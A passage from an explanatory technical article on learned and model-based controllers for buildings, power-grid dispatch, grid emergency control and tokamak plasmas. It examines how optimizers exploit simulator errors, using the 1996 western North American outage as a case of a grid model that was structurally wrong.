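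The team had to correct two problems. The students had moved out, and the heat lamps that replaced them gave off less heat than the training data reflected, so the model predicted temperatures that were too high and the controller cooled the office too early. The team retrained the model and the controller on about a month of recent data. Then, on a warm afternoon in March, the controller switched the cooling off even though the office was too hot, because it had never trained on such warm weather. The team fixed this by training the controller on all the past data with the updated model.

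Both problems can occur even when the model has the right sign. The lamps caused ordinary mismatch between model and building, and in March the controller failed in conditions it hadn't been trained on. Jiang and colleagues didn't run a controller trained on an LSTM in the office, so the trial shows that the constrained model was good enough but not that the constraint was necessary.

They also list six other reinforcement-learning trials in real buildings, with reported savings from about 4% to 50%. They name the training model for five entries, and each was either a physical simulation or a learned model with physical constraints. The savings aren't directly comparable, because the buildings, seasons and existing controls differed.

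Predictive control based on learned models has also succeeded. *Experimental Data-Driven Model Predictive Control of a Hospital HVAC System* (2021) reports a trial of heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) control in a real hospital during normal use. The team fitted Gaussian processes to the hospital's data, choosing the inputs partly from the building's geometry. The controller used up to 4.76% less electricity than common control methods.

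*Why has advanced commercial HVAC control not yet achieved its promise?* (2024) describes field tests at NEST, the research building that contains the Swiss apartment. Hanmin Cai and colleagues used a form of predictive control that works directly from recorded inputs and outputs, without first fitting a model. It performed well in the room where they had tuned it and in other rooms without further tuning.

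The theory behind this method requires the recorded inputs to be "persistently exciting", meaning varied enough to reveal how the system responds to them. The invented room's records don't meet this requirement because the cooling never varied independently of the weather. NEST therefore doesn't contradict the apartment study. A building's data can support good control if someone has varied the heating and cooling enough.

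### Checking a digital twin's answers

Di Natale and colleagues suggest using physically consistent networks in digital twins, where they could reduce calibration work and speed up slow simulations. An engineer who checks a twin against operating records learns whether it can forecast the building under its usual controls, but not whether it can predict what would happen if a new controller ran the building differently. A twin could forecast tomorrow's temperature well enough to reveal a faulty sensor and still be useless for choosing how much to cool.

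Updating the twin with more data may not help either. In the Syracuse study, Jiang and colleagues trained LSTMs on between 7 and 300 days of data, and the models trained on more data made larger errors in their responses to heating and cooling. The team suspects that changing weather made it harder for the networks to isolate the effect of the heating and cooling system. A few LSTMs did pass the response test after repeated attempts, so models of the same type can behave differently, and engineers should test each one.

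In the first check, which takes only minutes, the engineer runs the twin with extra heating, with extra cooling and with neither, and sees whether the temperatures come out in the right order. Checking the size of the response requires an experiment in the building. Jiang and colleagues propose measuring how the room temperature changes at different heating and cooling levels. In the invented room, running 2 kW of cooling instead of 4 on one 34 °C afternoon would be enough to distinguish the three formulas with an ordinary thermometer. The true formula predicts 27 °C, the no-effect formula 25 °C and the wrong-direction formula 24.5 °C.

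## Power dispatch optimized on simplified grid equations

Dispatch is the decision about how much power each generator should produce. A program looks for the cheapest plan that meets demand without overloading the grid, often every 5 to 15 minutes, according to *Bus Type Switching to Reduce Bound Violations in AC Power Flow* (2025). Grid operators often plan with equations they know to be incomplete, because the complete ones are harder to solve.

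Researchers usually test dispatch plans optimized on simplified equations against the complete equations, not on a live grid. The violations they report therefore show where the two models disagree, but not how closely the complete equations match a real grid during a disturbance.

### The complete equations and the linear ones

An alternating-current (AC) line carries two kinds of power. Active power, measured in megawatts (MW), does useful work. Reactive power surges back and forth between the grid and equipment such as motors. It delivers no net energy, but it adds to the current, and current heats the line. Engineers therefore rate a line by its apparent power, in megavolt-amperes (MVA), which combines the two:

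apparent power = √(active power² + reactive power²).

Active power divided by apparent power is called the power factor.

The AC power-flow equations relate the power entering or leaving each bus (a junction of lines, generators and customers) to the voltages there and at neighbouring buses. Each voltage has a size and a phase angle, which describes the timing of its wave. These equations are nonlinear, so searching them for the cheapest dispatch is slow on a large grid. The direct-current (DC) approximation, named for its resemblance to the equations of a direct-current circuit, uses a single linear rule for each line:

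active power flow = difference in phase angle / reactance,

where reactance measures how strongly the line opposes alternating current. Baker (2019), in *Solutions of DC OPF are Never AC Feasible*, sets out the assumptions behind this rule. (OPF, or optimal power flow, is the search for the cheapest dispatch.) Resistance is small compared with reactance, phase angles differ little between buses, every voltage is close to its nominal value, and the lines carry much less reactive than active power.

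### A line at its limit

In an example using the author's own arithmetic, a city can import power over a line rated at 100 MVA or buy it from a local plant for $20 more per megawatt-hour. The power factor is 0.95. The DC model ignores reactive power, so it treats the line's rating as a limit of 100 MW, and the cheapest plan imports 100 MW.

| Planned import (MW) | Line load in the AC equations (MVA) | Result |
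|---|---|---|
| 80 | 84.2 | Within the rating |
| 95 | 100.0 | At the rating |
| 100 | 105.3 | Overloaded |

The DC model understates the line's load by the same 5% in every row. At 80 MW the error does no harm because the line has spare capacity. But the search continues to 100 MW, since in the model each additional megawatt up to that point saves $20 an hour and breaks no limit. At 100 MW the line has no spare capacity left to absorb the error.

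In the vehicle-on-sand example, the search ended up where the model's error was largest. The proportional error in this dispatch example is the same everywhere, and it matters only because the search pushes the plan to a limit. This usually happens because the best dispatch normally lies on the edge of what the limits allow, as Hu and Zhang (2023) note in *Optimal Power Flow Based on Physical-Model-Integrated Neural Network with Worth-Learning Data Generation*.

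A low voltage makes the overload worse because the physical limit is on current, which is proportional to apparent power divided by voltage. If the voltage falls to 95% of its nominal value, the 100 MW plan produces 111% of the rated current.

### Why a DC plan never satisfies the AC equations

The DC model also ignores the power that lines lose as heat. From this alone, Baker proves that no dispatch can satisfy both sets of equations. The proof assumes that customers draw fixed amounts of active and reactive power, that power flows on at least one line, that resistances and reactances are positive, and that the matrix describing the network is symmetric. The argument then takes three steps:

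1. In the DC model, all the power that enters one end of a line comes out at the other. Adding up all the lines, total generation equals total demand.
2. In the AC equations, a line with resistance loses power whenever it carries current, so total generation must exceed total demand.
3. No set of generator outputs can do both.

In 5,000 random cases on a standard 14-bus test system, the gap in total generation widened as demand rose.

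Operators allow for losses in practice. They can let one generator, the slack generator, supply the missing power, or they can add fictitious demand to the model. Baker argues that after either correction, the DC solution's phase angles and uniform voltages still don't satisfy the AC equations.

A plan that is off by one kilowatt counts as infeasible, so "never feasible" is less alarming than it sounds. Similarly, two controllers that differ by a millionth of a point can form a reversed pair. The actual flows obey physics regardless of the plan, and the theorem doesn't show whether the error leads to a trivial correction by the slack generator or to a power cut.

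Zhao, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2021) found in *A Linear Outer Approximation of Line Losses for DC-based Optimal Power Flow* that the DC plan for a 1,354-bus test system appeared to cost 3.23% less than the reference AC plan. Each of three methods for adding estimated losses to the DC model cut the difference to 0.3% or less, so most of the apparent saving came from leaving out the cost of losses. MISO, a grid operator in North America, uses one of these methods in its real-time market.

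### How operators correct the plan

Many operators repeatedly adjust a DC plan until it satisfies the AC equations, according to a US energy regulator's report that Baker cites. *Bus Type Switching to Reduce Bound Violations in AC Power Flow* lists other measures operators take: switching lines, changing transformer settings, transferring power between areas, and running the DC program again with tighter limits.

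Tighter limits work as a safety margin. In the invented city, capping imports at 95 MW removes the overload and costs $100 an hour. But if the power factor falls to 0.90, the line carries 105.6 MVA and is overloaded again. A cap of 90 MW would prevent that overload too, but it would waste $100 an hour whenever the power factor was 0.95. Choosing the right margin therefore requires an estimate of reactive power, which the DC model can't provide.

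Johnson and Shin (2026), in *Quantifying the Cost of Restoring AC Feasibility for Approximate Optimal Power Flow*, estimated the lowest possible cost of the correction. For each plan, they looked for the smallest group of generators whose output had to change to satisfy the AC equations without cutting off any customers. They then calculated the cheapest dispatch that changed only those generators' output. The table gives averages over benchmark grids. The two relaxations replace the AC equations with looser ones that are easier to solve, and the last row shows the results of using the AC equations but stopping the solver early.

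| Method behind the original plan | Generators adjusted (share of total capacity) | Extra cost compared with the precise AC plan |
|---|---|---|
| DC approximation | 15.6% | 1.10% |
| Second-order cone relaxation | 17.2% | 0.68% |
| Quadratic convex relaxation | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| AC equations, solved loosely | 6.1% | 0.42% |

Operators' rule-of-thumb corrections could cost more than Johnson and Shin's, because Johnson and Shin let their program freely readjust every voltage and all reactive power. But they stopped at the first group of generators that worked, and adjusting more generators would lower the cost.

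They conclude that markets would gain from using the AC equations directly. Speed is less of an obstacle than it was, because a graphics processor can solve the AC dispatch problem for a grid with 78,484 buses in about 16 seconds, compared with about 390 seconds on an ordinary processor. Solving the AC dispatch problem while also deciding which generators to switch on is still an open problem.

### Neural networks as fast solvers

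A neural surrogate, a network trained on solved examples, can also save time. Hu and Zhang built one that produces a dispatch in about 0.1 milliseconds. On test systems with 30 to 118 buses, a conventional program took 15 to 79 milliseconds with the DC equations and 0.5 to 1.6 seconds with the AC equations. The surrogate's dispatches broke the limits by 10.9 MW on average, compared with 24.4 MW for the DC dispatches.

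Surrogates tend to make mistakes where a limit takes effect. Hu and Zhang illustrate this with a network of three buses, a cheap generator that can produce 4 units of power, and an expensive one. The cheap generator covers all demand and losses until demand reaches 3.84 units. Above that, it stays at its limit and the expensive one supplies the rest, so a graph of the best dispatch bends sharply at 3.84. A neural network trained on four random examples, none near the bend, smoothed out the bend and got the dispatch wrong there. A large grid has a huge number of such bends, and random examples will miss most of them.

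Their remedy is to search for the missing training examples, which are levels of demand that a valid dispatch could meet but for which the network's dispatch breaks the limits badly. A conventional solver then computes a correct dispatch for each one, and the network trains on the results. Compared with training on random examples, this cut violations by about half, and finding each example took only 0.056 seconds. The remaining violations averaged 21 MW on the largest system.

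### Searching for the largest error

Parker (2026), in *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model*, used a similar search to find how wrong a surrogate can be. The surrogate, CANOS-PF, is a graph neural network that passes information between neighbouring buses along the lines. It predicts the voltages and power flows that result from a dispatch, but doesn't choose the dispatch. Parker trained it on 48,600 solved cases for a 14-bus test system.

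The first search looked for the inputs with the greatest difference between the network's prediction and the AC solution. It could change the generators' active power and voltage settings within their normal limits, but not the demand. It found errors of up to 0.08 per unit in voltage (8% of the nominal value) and 3.7 per unit in reactive power (370 megavars on the customary 100 MVA base).

The second search is closer to what an optimizer might run into. It started from a training example and looked for the smallest change after which two things were true:

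- the network predicted a voltage of at least 0.94 at a chosen bus, which is within the limit, and
- the AC equations gave 0.90 or less, which is well outside it.

Parker tried this for nine buses and ten training examples, and the search succeeded in 64 of the 90 attempts. In most of the successes, changing one or two settings was enough. In one case, the search changed only a single generator's voltage, by 0.04 per unit to 0.97.

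Mean squared error, the usual measure of accuracy, was only 0.0003 on the network's training data, too low to suggest such errors. On the 87 cases from the two searches, it was 0.7, more than 2,000 times as large. The cases in the 26 failed attempts may still be unsafe, because the solver searches only locally and can miss a solution. Parker also expects that a search able to vary demand would find worse cases.

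These results show that harmful errors exist close to ordinary operating points, but they don't show that minimizing the cost of dispatch would lead to those errors. Many of the cases have generator voltages near their lower limit. Minimizing cost may seldom lead to such voltages, because delivering the same power at a lower voltage takes more current and loses more energy as heat. A direct test would minimize cost using the surrogate and then check the resulting plans with the AC equations.

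### Small voltage errors and large imbalances

A surrogate can also predict every voltage quite accurately and still describe an impossible state. Suppose a line has a reactance of 0.01 per unit, and the surrogate gets the phase angle at one end wrong by 0.001 radians, or 0.06 degrees. By the DC rule, the predicted flow is then wrong by 0.001/0.01 = 0.1 per unit, or 10 MW on a 100 MVA base. If the angles at both ends are wrong by this amount, the errors cancel when they are in the same direction and make the flow wrong by 20 MW when they are in opposite directions.

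Kim, Conrad and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed but Not Physics-Consistent*, measured this effect for four neural solvers on a model of the grid of Great Britain with 2,224 buses. They put the predicted voltages into the AC equations and calculated how far the power at each bus failed to balance. For comparison, they also used a predictor that ignores its input and always gives each bus its average voltage. The table shows the solvers' results after the team had removed each one's average error:

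| Prediction | Voltage error (% of nominal) | Angle error (degrees) | Average imbalance per bus (MVA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the average | 2.3 | 6.8 | 12.1 |
| PIGNN-GC | 1.4 | 0.8 | 16.7 |
| GridSFM | 1.1 | 1.8 | 8.3 |
| gridfm-graphkit | 0.8 | 0.4 | 7.7 |
| LUMINA | 1.8 | 1.4 | 21.4 |

PIGNN-GC and LUMINA predicted both voltages and angles better than the constant predictor did, yet they violated the power balance more because of how their errors combined across buses. In correct solutions, values at different buses vary together, and 16 patterns each for voltage and angle account for about 99% of the variation. In random tests, an error outside these patterns typically disturbed the power balance about 1,500 times as much as an equally large error within them.

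### What a worst-case bound adds

A low average imbalance can hide a large one at a single bus. After a correction by the team, the best result for gridfm-graphkit was an average imbalance of 4.6 MVA per bus, but the largest at any bus was about 508 MVA. Even that maximum covers only the test cases. *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020) points out that the worst violation in a data set is only a lower bound on the worst possible one, because an input between the recorded ones may produce a larger violation.

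A search like Parker's raises that lower bound but can't rule out a worse violation. Formal verification calculates an upper bound on the violation across all inputs in a given range. *Learning Optimal Power Flow* used an exact method and found that the worst violations could be substantial. In 18 of 35 tests, the generator that exceeded its limit most was the slack generator, which has to cover any difference between predicted generation and demand.

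Exact methods become slow for large networks, so faster ones calculate a looser limit. The simplest version follows the range of possible values through the network one step at a time. Take the small network

f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

for inputs between 0 and 2. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so f must lie between −1 and 2. In fact it lies between 0 and 1, because the two terms can't take their extreme values independently. The calculated limit is safe but pessimistic.

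In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025), Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues use a tighter method of this kind to train the network to reduce its worst possible violation as well as its average error. They report substantially smaller verified violations with little loss of accuracy on systems with 57 to 793 buses.

The guarantee affects the choice of surrogate. A network that predicts only the generator settings needs a conventional solver to work out the rest of the grid's state, and the fast bounding methods can't follow values through that solver. A network that predicts every voltage doesn't need the solver, but the demand implied by its voltages may differ from the actual demand. Giraud and colleagues accept a system-wide mismatch of up to 1%.

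### Checking and repairing an answer

Grid engineers have an advantage over people training walking robots because they can check a proposed answer by substituting it into the AC equations, which is much quicker than solving them. The residual, the amount by which the equations fail to hold, shows how inconsistent the answer is even when the correct answer is unknown. Stiasny and Cremer (2026), in *Residual Power Flow for Neural Solvers*, found that large residuals on a 9-bus system identified the predictions with unusually large errors.

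Kim and colleagues tested two repairs. The first, called projection, removes the part of a prediction that lies outside the 16 usual patterns. The second is one step of Newton's method, which conventional solvers repeat until the imbalance has practically vanished. It uses the AC equations to estimate how each voltage affects the imbalance, then changes the voltages to cancel it. The table shows the average imbalance per bus in MVA:

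| Solver | Before repair | After projection | After projection and one Newton step |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGNN-GC | 16.7 | 5.5 | 0.15 |
| GridSFM | 8.3 | 5.1 | 0.12 |
| gridfm-graphkit | 7.7 | 4.6 | 0.07 |
| LUMINA | 21.4 | 6.7 | 0.17 |

The Newton step helps far more because it uses the actual equations, whereas projection only makes a prediction look more like past solutions. When the team changed how demand was spread across the country, PIGNN-GC's average imbalance after projection rose from 5.8 to 10.0 MVA. Rederiving the patterns from data with the new demand reduced it to 7.4 MVA, and also re-estimating the solver's average error reduced it to 6.8 MVA.

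Neither repair makes a bad dispatch acceptable. A perfectly balanced solution would show the true load on the city's import line, 105.3 MVA, but someone would still have to reduce the import.

An optimizer can minimize cost plus a penalty on the residual, which is how Stiasny and Cremer use their surrogate. If breaking a limit by e megawatts saves 20e dollars and the penalty is λe²/2, the optimizer chooses e = 20/λ. A larger λ therefore makes the violation smaller but never removes it.

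The surrogate also has to predict the residual well for invalid plans, because the optimizer passes through many of them before reaching a valid one. Stiasny and Cremer trained one network on valid operating points only and another on invalid ones. The two were almost equally accurate on valid points, but the second network's residual error on invalid points was less than a tenth of the first's.

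*Learning to Pursue AC Optimal Power Flow Solutions with Feasibility Guarantees* (Ajeyemi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that turning a surrogate's answer into a fully valid dispatch can take so much computing that it cancels the gain in speed. The paper proposes a method for local distribution grids with equipment such as solar panels, in which a neural network predicts only the next small adjustment to each device. Sensors or an AC calculation then supply the resulting voltages and currents, which the network uses to choose the next adjustment. An error in one step therefore shows up in the next readings, and the controller can respond to it.

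Under certain assumptions, Ajeyemi and colleagues prove a bound on how far the limits can be exceeded, even if the process stops early. An engineer can tighten the limits by that amount during training so that the real limits still hold. Like the 95 MW cap, this adds a margin, but the margin is based on the surrogate's worst error instead of a guess at the power factor. In a simulation of a grid with 93 nodes, the method kept voltages within their limits while renewable generation was high.

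## Grid controllers trained in simulation, and how well grid models match the grid

An engineer can check a dispatch plan by substituting it into the AC equations, but those equations describe a grid that has settled into a steady state. A controller that acts in the seconds after a fault also depends on a model of how generators, motors and control equipment respond while voltages are still changing. Engineers can check that part of the model only against recordings of real disturbances, and large disturbances are rare. Researchers have nevertheless trained controllers in simulation to reroute power, disconnect customers in an emergency and regulate voltage.

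### Rerouting power

When a line carries too much power, an operator can shift some of it to other lines by changing how lines, generators and customers connect inside a substation. Switching costs almost nothing, but a single substation can have more than 65,000 arrangements. The French grid operator RTE built the simulator Grid2Op for such tasks, and the Learning to Run a Power Network contests used it. Entrants chose their own inputs and actions, and each contest had its own data, so the results are hard to compare.

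*RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) defines a standard set of tasks in Grid2Op. A controller must keep a grid running for a month, in five-minute steps, while maintenance and random failures take lines out of service. The score is the share of the month that passes before demand goes unmet or part of the grid is cut off. On a grid with 14 substations, the best controller lasted 99% of the month on average. It acted only when a line exceeded 95% of its capacity, and without this rule the same algorithm lasted 74%. On grids with 36 and 118 substations, no controller lasted more than 29% of the month.

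Marchesini and colleagues trained and scored the controllers in the same simulator, so it's impossible to tell from the scores whether any controller relied on an error in it. They list ways in which Grid2Op differs from practice. For example, real operators do everything they can to keep lines from overheating, but in the benchmark an overloaded line can stay in service for two steps, or ten minutes, before the simulator disconnects it. A controller could use those ten minutes as spare capacity, though it would receive a lower reward. The controllers did overload lines, but it's unclear from the results whether this helped them last longer.

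### Shedding load in an emergency

After a short circuit, the voltage on a grid should recover within a second or two. If many air-conditioner motors stall during the short circuit, they can keep the voltage low for several seconds. Disconnecting some customers (load shedding) lets the voltage recover. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Power System Emergency Control using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller to do this on a simulated 39-bus grid. Every tenth of a second, it measures the voltages and, at each of three buses, either disconnects another 20% of the original load or does nothing. Training penalizes the controller for low voltage and for every customer it disconnects, and adds a very large penalty if any voltage is still below 95% of nominal four seconds after the short circuit.

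The team trained the controller on faults at three places, then tested it in the same simulator on 960 scenarios with different faults and levels of demand. In half of them, the team also raised two parameters that govern when the motors stall by 10%, to imitate the errors of a real grid model. The table compares the learned controller with model predictive control (MPC) in the scenarios that required load shedding:

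| Motor parameters in the test | Scenarios that required load shedding | Share in which the learned controller beat MPC |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 229 | 57% |
| Two raised by 10% | 233 | 91% |

The change made load shedding necessary in only four more scenarios but greatly widened the learned controller's lead. Huang and colleagues conclude that MPC depends heavily on an accurate model, while their controller is "model-free" and more robust. "Model-free" describes only the algorithm, since the controller was trained entirely in a simulator, over 1.2 million steps.

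One plausible reason for the difference is that MPC, which plans with exact predictions, disconnects just enough load to meet the voltage limit in its model. If the real motors stall a little differently, the voltage ends up just below the limit and the large penalty applies. The learned controller was trained on a variety of faults and reacts to the last second of measured voltages, so it may leave more margin. But the table counts only wins, so the learned controller's results may also have become worse when the motors changed, just by less than MPC's.

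Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) later trained controllers to adapt quickly to new operating conditions in *Learning and Fast Adaptation for Grid Emergency Control*. They reported that these controllers performed better on a standard 300-bus system than earlier learned controllers and model predictive control (MPC).

### Voltage control with the wrong line data

Solar plants and batteries connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices that can also supply or absorb reactive power. A controller can adjust this reactive power to keep local voltages within limits and reduce the energy that lines lose as heat. Calculating the adjustment requires the resistance and reactance of every line, but utilities usually work these out from the type and length of the wire instead of measuring them.

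Liu and Wu (2020), in *Two-stage Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inverter-based Volt-VAR Control in Active Distribution Networks*, trained controllers on a network model with approximate line values, then moved them to a second simulation with different line values, which stood in for the real network. One controller trained only on the approximate model. Another trained against an adversary, a second learning program that changed the line values within set limits to minimize the controller's return, rather than drawing them at random as domain randomization does.

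The table shows how the controllers performed on the "real" network before they had learned anything from it. The violation index is the sum of the squares of the amounts by which voltages fall outside their limits, multiplied here by 1,000.

| Method | Losses, 33 buses (MW) | Violation index, 33 buses | Losses, 69 buses (MW) | Violation index, 69 buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional optimizer, approximate model | 0.92 | 2.19 | 0.31 | 1.18 |
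| RL, approximate model | 0.81 | 1.81 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| RL, trained against the adversary | 0.69 | 1.10 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| RL, no earlier training | 2.39 | 3.58 | 1.72 | 1.74 |
| Ideal solution, true line values | 0.65 | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |

On the 33-bus network, the conventional optimizer had higher losses than the ideal solution and also broke the voltage limits. Ordinary model mismatch is enough to explain this. The 69-bus result looks more like exploitation, because losses were 11% lower than in the ideal solution, which was possible only because voltages were outside their limits. The optimizer probably raised voltages to reduce losses, up to what the approximate model showed as the limit, and so exceeded the limit on the "real" network. Liu and Wu don't report which limit the voltages broke, so this explanation is a guess.

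Training against the adversary lowered both the violation index and losses on the smaller network. On the larger one, it cut the violation index by almost 80% but raised losses by 8%. The adversary's changes to the lines also need to be limited, or the controller becomes overcautious.

The last RL row shows why utilities don't want a controller to start learning on a live grid. The controller in that row had no earlier training, and its losses began at between three and five times the ideal.

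None of these studies ran a controller on a live grid. The rerouting controllers were not tested on a second model, and the other two studies changed only the model's parameter values, such as line resistance. A power failure in 1996 showed that a grid model can be wrong in ways that no change to its parameter values would reproduce.

### The outage of August 10, 1996

On the afternoon of August 10, 1996, the grid of western North America broke into four islands, and 7.49 million customers lost power. Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt, working at the Bonneville Power Administration (BPA), a federal power agency in Oregon, reconstructed the event in *Model Validation for the August 10,1996 WSCC System Outage* (1999).

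Large amounts of power were flowing south to California. At 15:42:37 a major line near Portland sagged close to a tree and shut down, and its 1,300 MW shifted to other lines, some of which then carried up to 115% of their rating. About five minutes later, one of the overloaded lines sagged into a tree, and at almost the same time generators at the McNary dam began to shut down because their protection equipment malfunctioned. In the *RL2Grid* benchmark, the overloaded line that hit the tree would have been safe for another five minutes.

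The power flowing to California then began to rise and fall about every four seconds. Whether such an oscillation dies out depends on its damping ratio, ζ. Each swing is roughly e^(−2πζ) times as large as the one before, so damping of 5% shrinks each swing to 73% of the last, while negative damping makes the swings grow. At 15:48:52, little more than a minute after the first McNary generator shut down, the lines to California disconnected and the grid split into separate pieces.

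The standard planning model, which the region's utilities had supplied with data, gave a very different result for the same sequence of failures. Its oscillations died out. Voltages didn't decline, and the dip in frequency was only 60% of the recorded one. Kosterev and colleagues changed five parts of the model:

| Part of the grid | Standard planning model | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-current line from Oregon to Los Angeles | Two terminals and simplified controls, which held its power steady | Four terminals and detailed controls, which let its power swing |
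| Automatic generation control, which adjusts power plants to restore frequency and planned flows | Missing | Added at three hydroelectric plants |
| Large steam plants | Raised their output at once when frequency fell | No immediate response |
| Voltage controls at plants on and near the lower Columbia River | Didn't reproduce the limited voltage support | Added control actions and limits on reactive power |
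| Customers in the Northwest and Canada | Drew constant current | A mixture of motors and other loads |

The corrected model reproduced the growing oscillations. The growth figures are the author's arithmetic from the damping ratios:

| Stage | Recorded damping | Each recorded swing compared with the last | Damping in the corrected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the oscillations | About 0% | 1.00 times | 0% |
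| After automatic generation control raised output | −2.66% | 1.18 times | −2.62% |
| Just before the break-up | −7.62% | 1.61 times | −6.35% |

Most of the five faults were structural errors, so randomizing the old model's parameters would not have corrected them.

The close match at the end doesn't show how well the model would predict another event, because it partly reflects a fit to this one. After the first four corrections, the simulated oscillations were still too heavily damped, so the team changed the customer loads to improve the comparison. The changes were reasonable, because air conditioners and irrigation pumps were running that Saturday.

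### How a wrong model sets a transfer limit

Utilities use such models to decide how much power a group of lines may carry. Planners simulate a failure, check that the grid recovers, raise the flow and repeat. The limit is the highest flow at which the simulated grid recovers, minus any margin.

In an invented example, planners require damping of at least 3% after the worst failure they consider. Their model overstates damping by four percentage points at every flow:

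| Power sent south (MW) | Damping in the model | Damping on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 9% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 6% | 2% |
| 4,000 | 3% | −1% |

The planners set the limit at 4,000 MW. If power is cheaper in the north, the dispatch program will schedule the full amount, just as it filled the city's import line. The grid may then run at 4,000 MW for months without trouble, because the error matters only after a failure, when each swing is about 6% larger than the last. At 2,000 MW, the oscillations after the same failure would die out, and nobody would have reason to suspect the model.

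Before the outage, utilities in the region used the standard model for both planning and operating studies. Afterwards, they added the corrections to their studies of transfer limits as an interim measure. A limit based on the standard model could therefore have allowed flows at which the real grid had too little damping. Kosterev and colleagues don't calculate how much lower the limits should have been on August 10. The outage also had causes that a better model would not have fixed, including untrimmed trees and faulty protection equipment at McNary, though lower flows might have left the grid better able to withstand those failures.

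No learning controller was involved in the outage, so the case shows only an opportunity for exploitation. A controller trained on the old model and rewarded for delivering cheap power to California would not have learned to keep flows low, because the simulated oscillations always died out. It could also have searched far more combinations of flows, generators and voltage settings than human planners can, and so found operating points where the model overstated damping even more.

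### Grid models since 1996

The North American SynchroPhasor Initiative (NASPI) counts inaccurate models among the causes of several North American outages, including the 1996 failure. According to *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015), that failure led the western grid's coordinating council to require performance tests of power plants, with updates every five years, and to use the results to check the models. Engineers can now compare a model with each disturbance in detail using synchrophasors, which are precisely timed measurements taken many times a second.

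Customer loads are harder to test than power plants because they change with the weather and the time of day, and nobody controls them centrally. Slides on load modelling from NASPI (2016) conclude that engineers can tune load models to reproduce past events accurately, but that the models predict future responses "only in principle, and not in detail". This matters for the load-shedding controller, which depends above all on how air conditioners behave after a fault. Its simulator represents many air conditioners as a single motor, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the parameters of such a combined model are uncertain. Changing two of those parameters by 10% is a mild test of the controller if engineers can't predict the real response in detail.

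The grid now also includes solar plants, wind farms and batteries that connect through inverters, and their control software largely determines how they respond to a fault. A model with an outdated setting can show a plant staying connected through a fault that would actually make it shut down. In May 2025, nearly three decades after the western outage, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, issued an alert on the performance and modelling of inverter-based plants.

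### Safe training and safe use

Liu and David (2026) write in *Introduction to Digital Twins for the Smart Grid* that digital twins can let engineers train control algorithms safely, without the risk of disrupting the grid. The training itself is safe because a mistake in a simulator doesn't cut off any customers, but this doesn't show that the finished controller will be safe when it runs the real grid. Training in the delay-free motor simulator was also safe, but the resulting gain made the real shaft shake.

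The argument for digital twins depends partly on live data. Liu and David reserve the term "digital twin" for systems that receive measurements automatically and can also control the equipment. The three learned controllers trained on simpler simulations of standard test grids, with no live connection to a physical grid.

Live data alone would not have fixed the 1996 model. Kosterev and colleagues started their first simulation from flows that matched control-room measurements taken shortly before the oscillations began. The simulated grid therefore started in the right state, yet it recovered while the real grid broke up. The measurements also came only every two seconds, or about two per swing, which is too few to show the shape of an oscillation clearly.

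Liu and David acknowledge that any model is valid only under certain conditions. For safety-critical tasks such as real-time stability control, they prefer hand-built models, which are easier to inspect and certify than neural surrogates. The 1996 model was hand-built, and its transparency helped engineers find and replace the faulty parts, but they knew where to look only after the outage.

A human check can catch some errors before they do harm. Liu and David describe digital twins that have the technical ability to control a system but leave the decision to a person. A person could review rerouting decisions, which a controller makes every five minutes, but not load shedding, because the standard that Huang and colleagues used requires voltage to return to 80% of nominal within a third of a second. Slower emergencies can also overwhelm people. In the 2011 blackout in the southwestern United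 States, operators had 11 minutes, which was not enough time to understand the causes and respond effectively.

Most of the checking for fast controllers has to happen in advance. Engineers can replay recorded disturbances in the twin, as BPA did, and reject the twin if it shows recovery where the grid collapsed. But these recordings, like a building's operating records, don't show what would have happened under different control actions. For example, no recording from 1996 shows how the grid would have responded if a new controller had disconnected customers at three substations.

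## Fusion plasma control that avoids what the simulator gets wrong

Fusion researchers can try a new controller on the real machine for a second or two and then switch it off, which grid engineers can't do. The machine is often a tokamak, a ring-shaped vessel in which magnetic fields hold a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons separate from their atoms. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained controllers in a plasma simulator and ran them without further training on TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne with a vessel 1.5 metres high.

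The controller has to hold the plasma in position, keep the right electric current flowing through it and give it a chosen shape. Ten thousand times a second, it reads 92 magnetic and electrical measurements and sends a voltage command to each of 19 magnetic coils. Tall, narrow plasmas hold their heat better than round ones but are unstable, because any vertical drift speeds up as it grows. In the hardest shape the team tried, the instability grew at a rate of about 1,400 per second. At that rate, an uncorrected drift grows by about 15% between one command and the next and doubles in about half a millisecond. Even a very short delay missing from the simulator could therefore matter.

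Engineers usually calculate the coil currents in advance and add separate feedback loops for the plasma's position, current and shape. This takes a lot of work for each new shape. The learned controller replaces these loops with one neural network, small enough to run in 50 microseconds.

### Keeping training away from known errors

The simulator, FGE, calculates the magnetic forces on the plasma and the currents in the coils and vessel. It uses simple curves to describe how heat and current are distributed inside the plasma, rather than calculating how they spread. The curves depend on the plasma's pressure and on how strongly the current concentrates at the centre. Degrave and colleagues varied both quantities, along with the plasma's electrical resistance, between simulated runs (a form of domain randomization), using ranges from past TCV experiments. This variation can make up for the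 missing physics as long as the real plasma stays close to one of the simulated curves.

The team also used TCV data to estimate the sensors' delay and noise, and the power supplies' delay and constant voltage error. They added all of these to the simulator, along with a second voltage error that varied randomly between runs.

The team knew the simulator was still poor in some conditions, and they kept training away from those conditions with what they call "learned-region avoidance". The reward can fall as the simulated machine approaches an unwanted condition, or the program can stop the run and give the controller a large negative reward. The team used the same stopping rules to enforce operating limits, such as the maximum coil current.

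For example, a real power supply can get stuck at zero current when the current in its coil reverses and the controller requests too little voltage. The team's model of the supplies covered only delays and voltage errors, so the team lowered the reward for coil currents near zero. The controller learned to raise the voltage when it reversed a current, which avoids the sticking. The team needed to know when a supply sticks but didn't have to simulate it. The voltage filter that Xu and Tran added to their cart-pole avoided wheel slip in much the same way.

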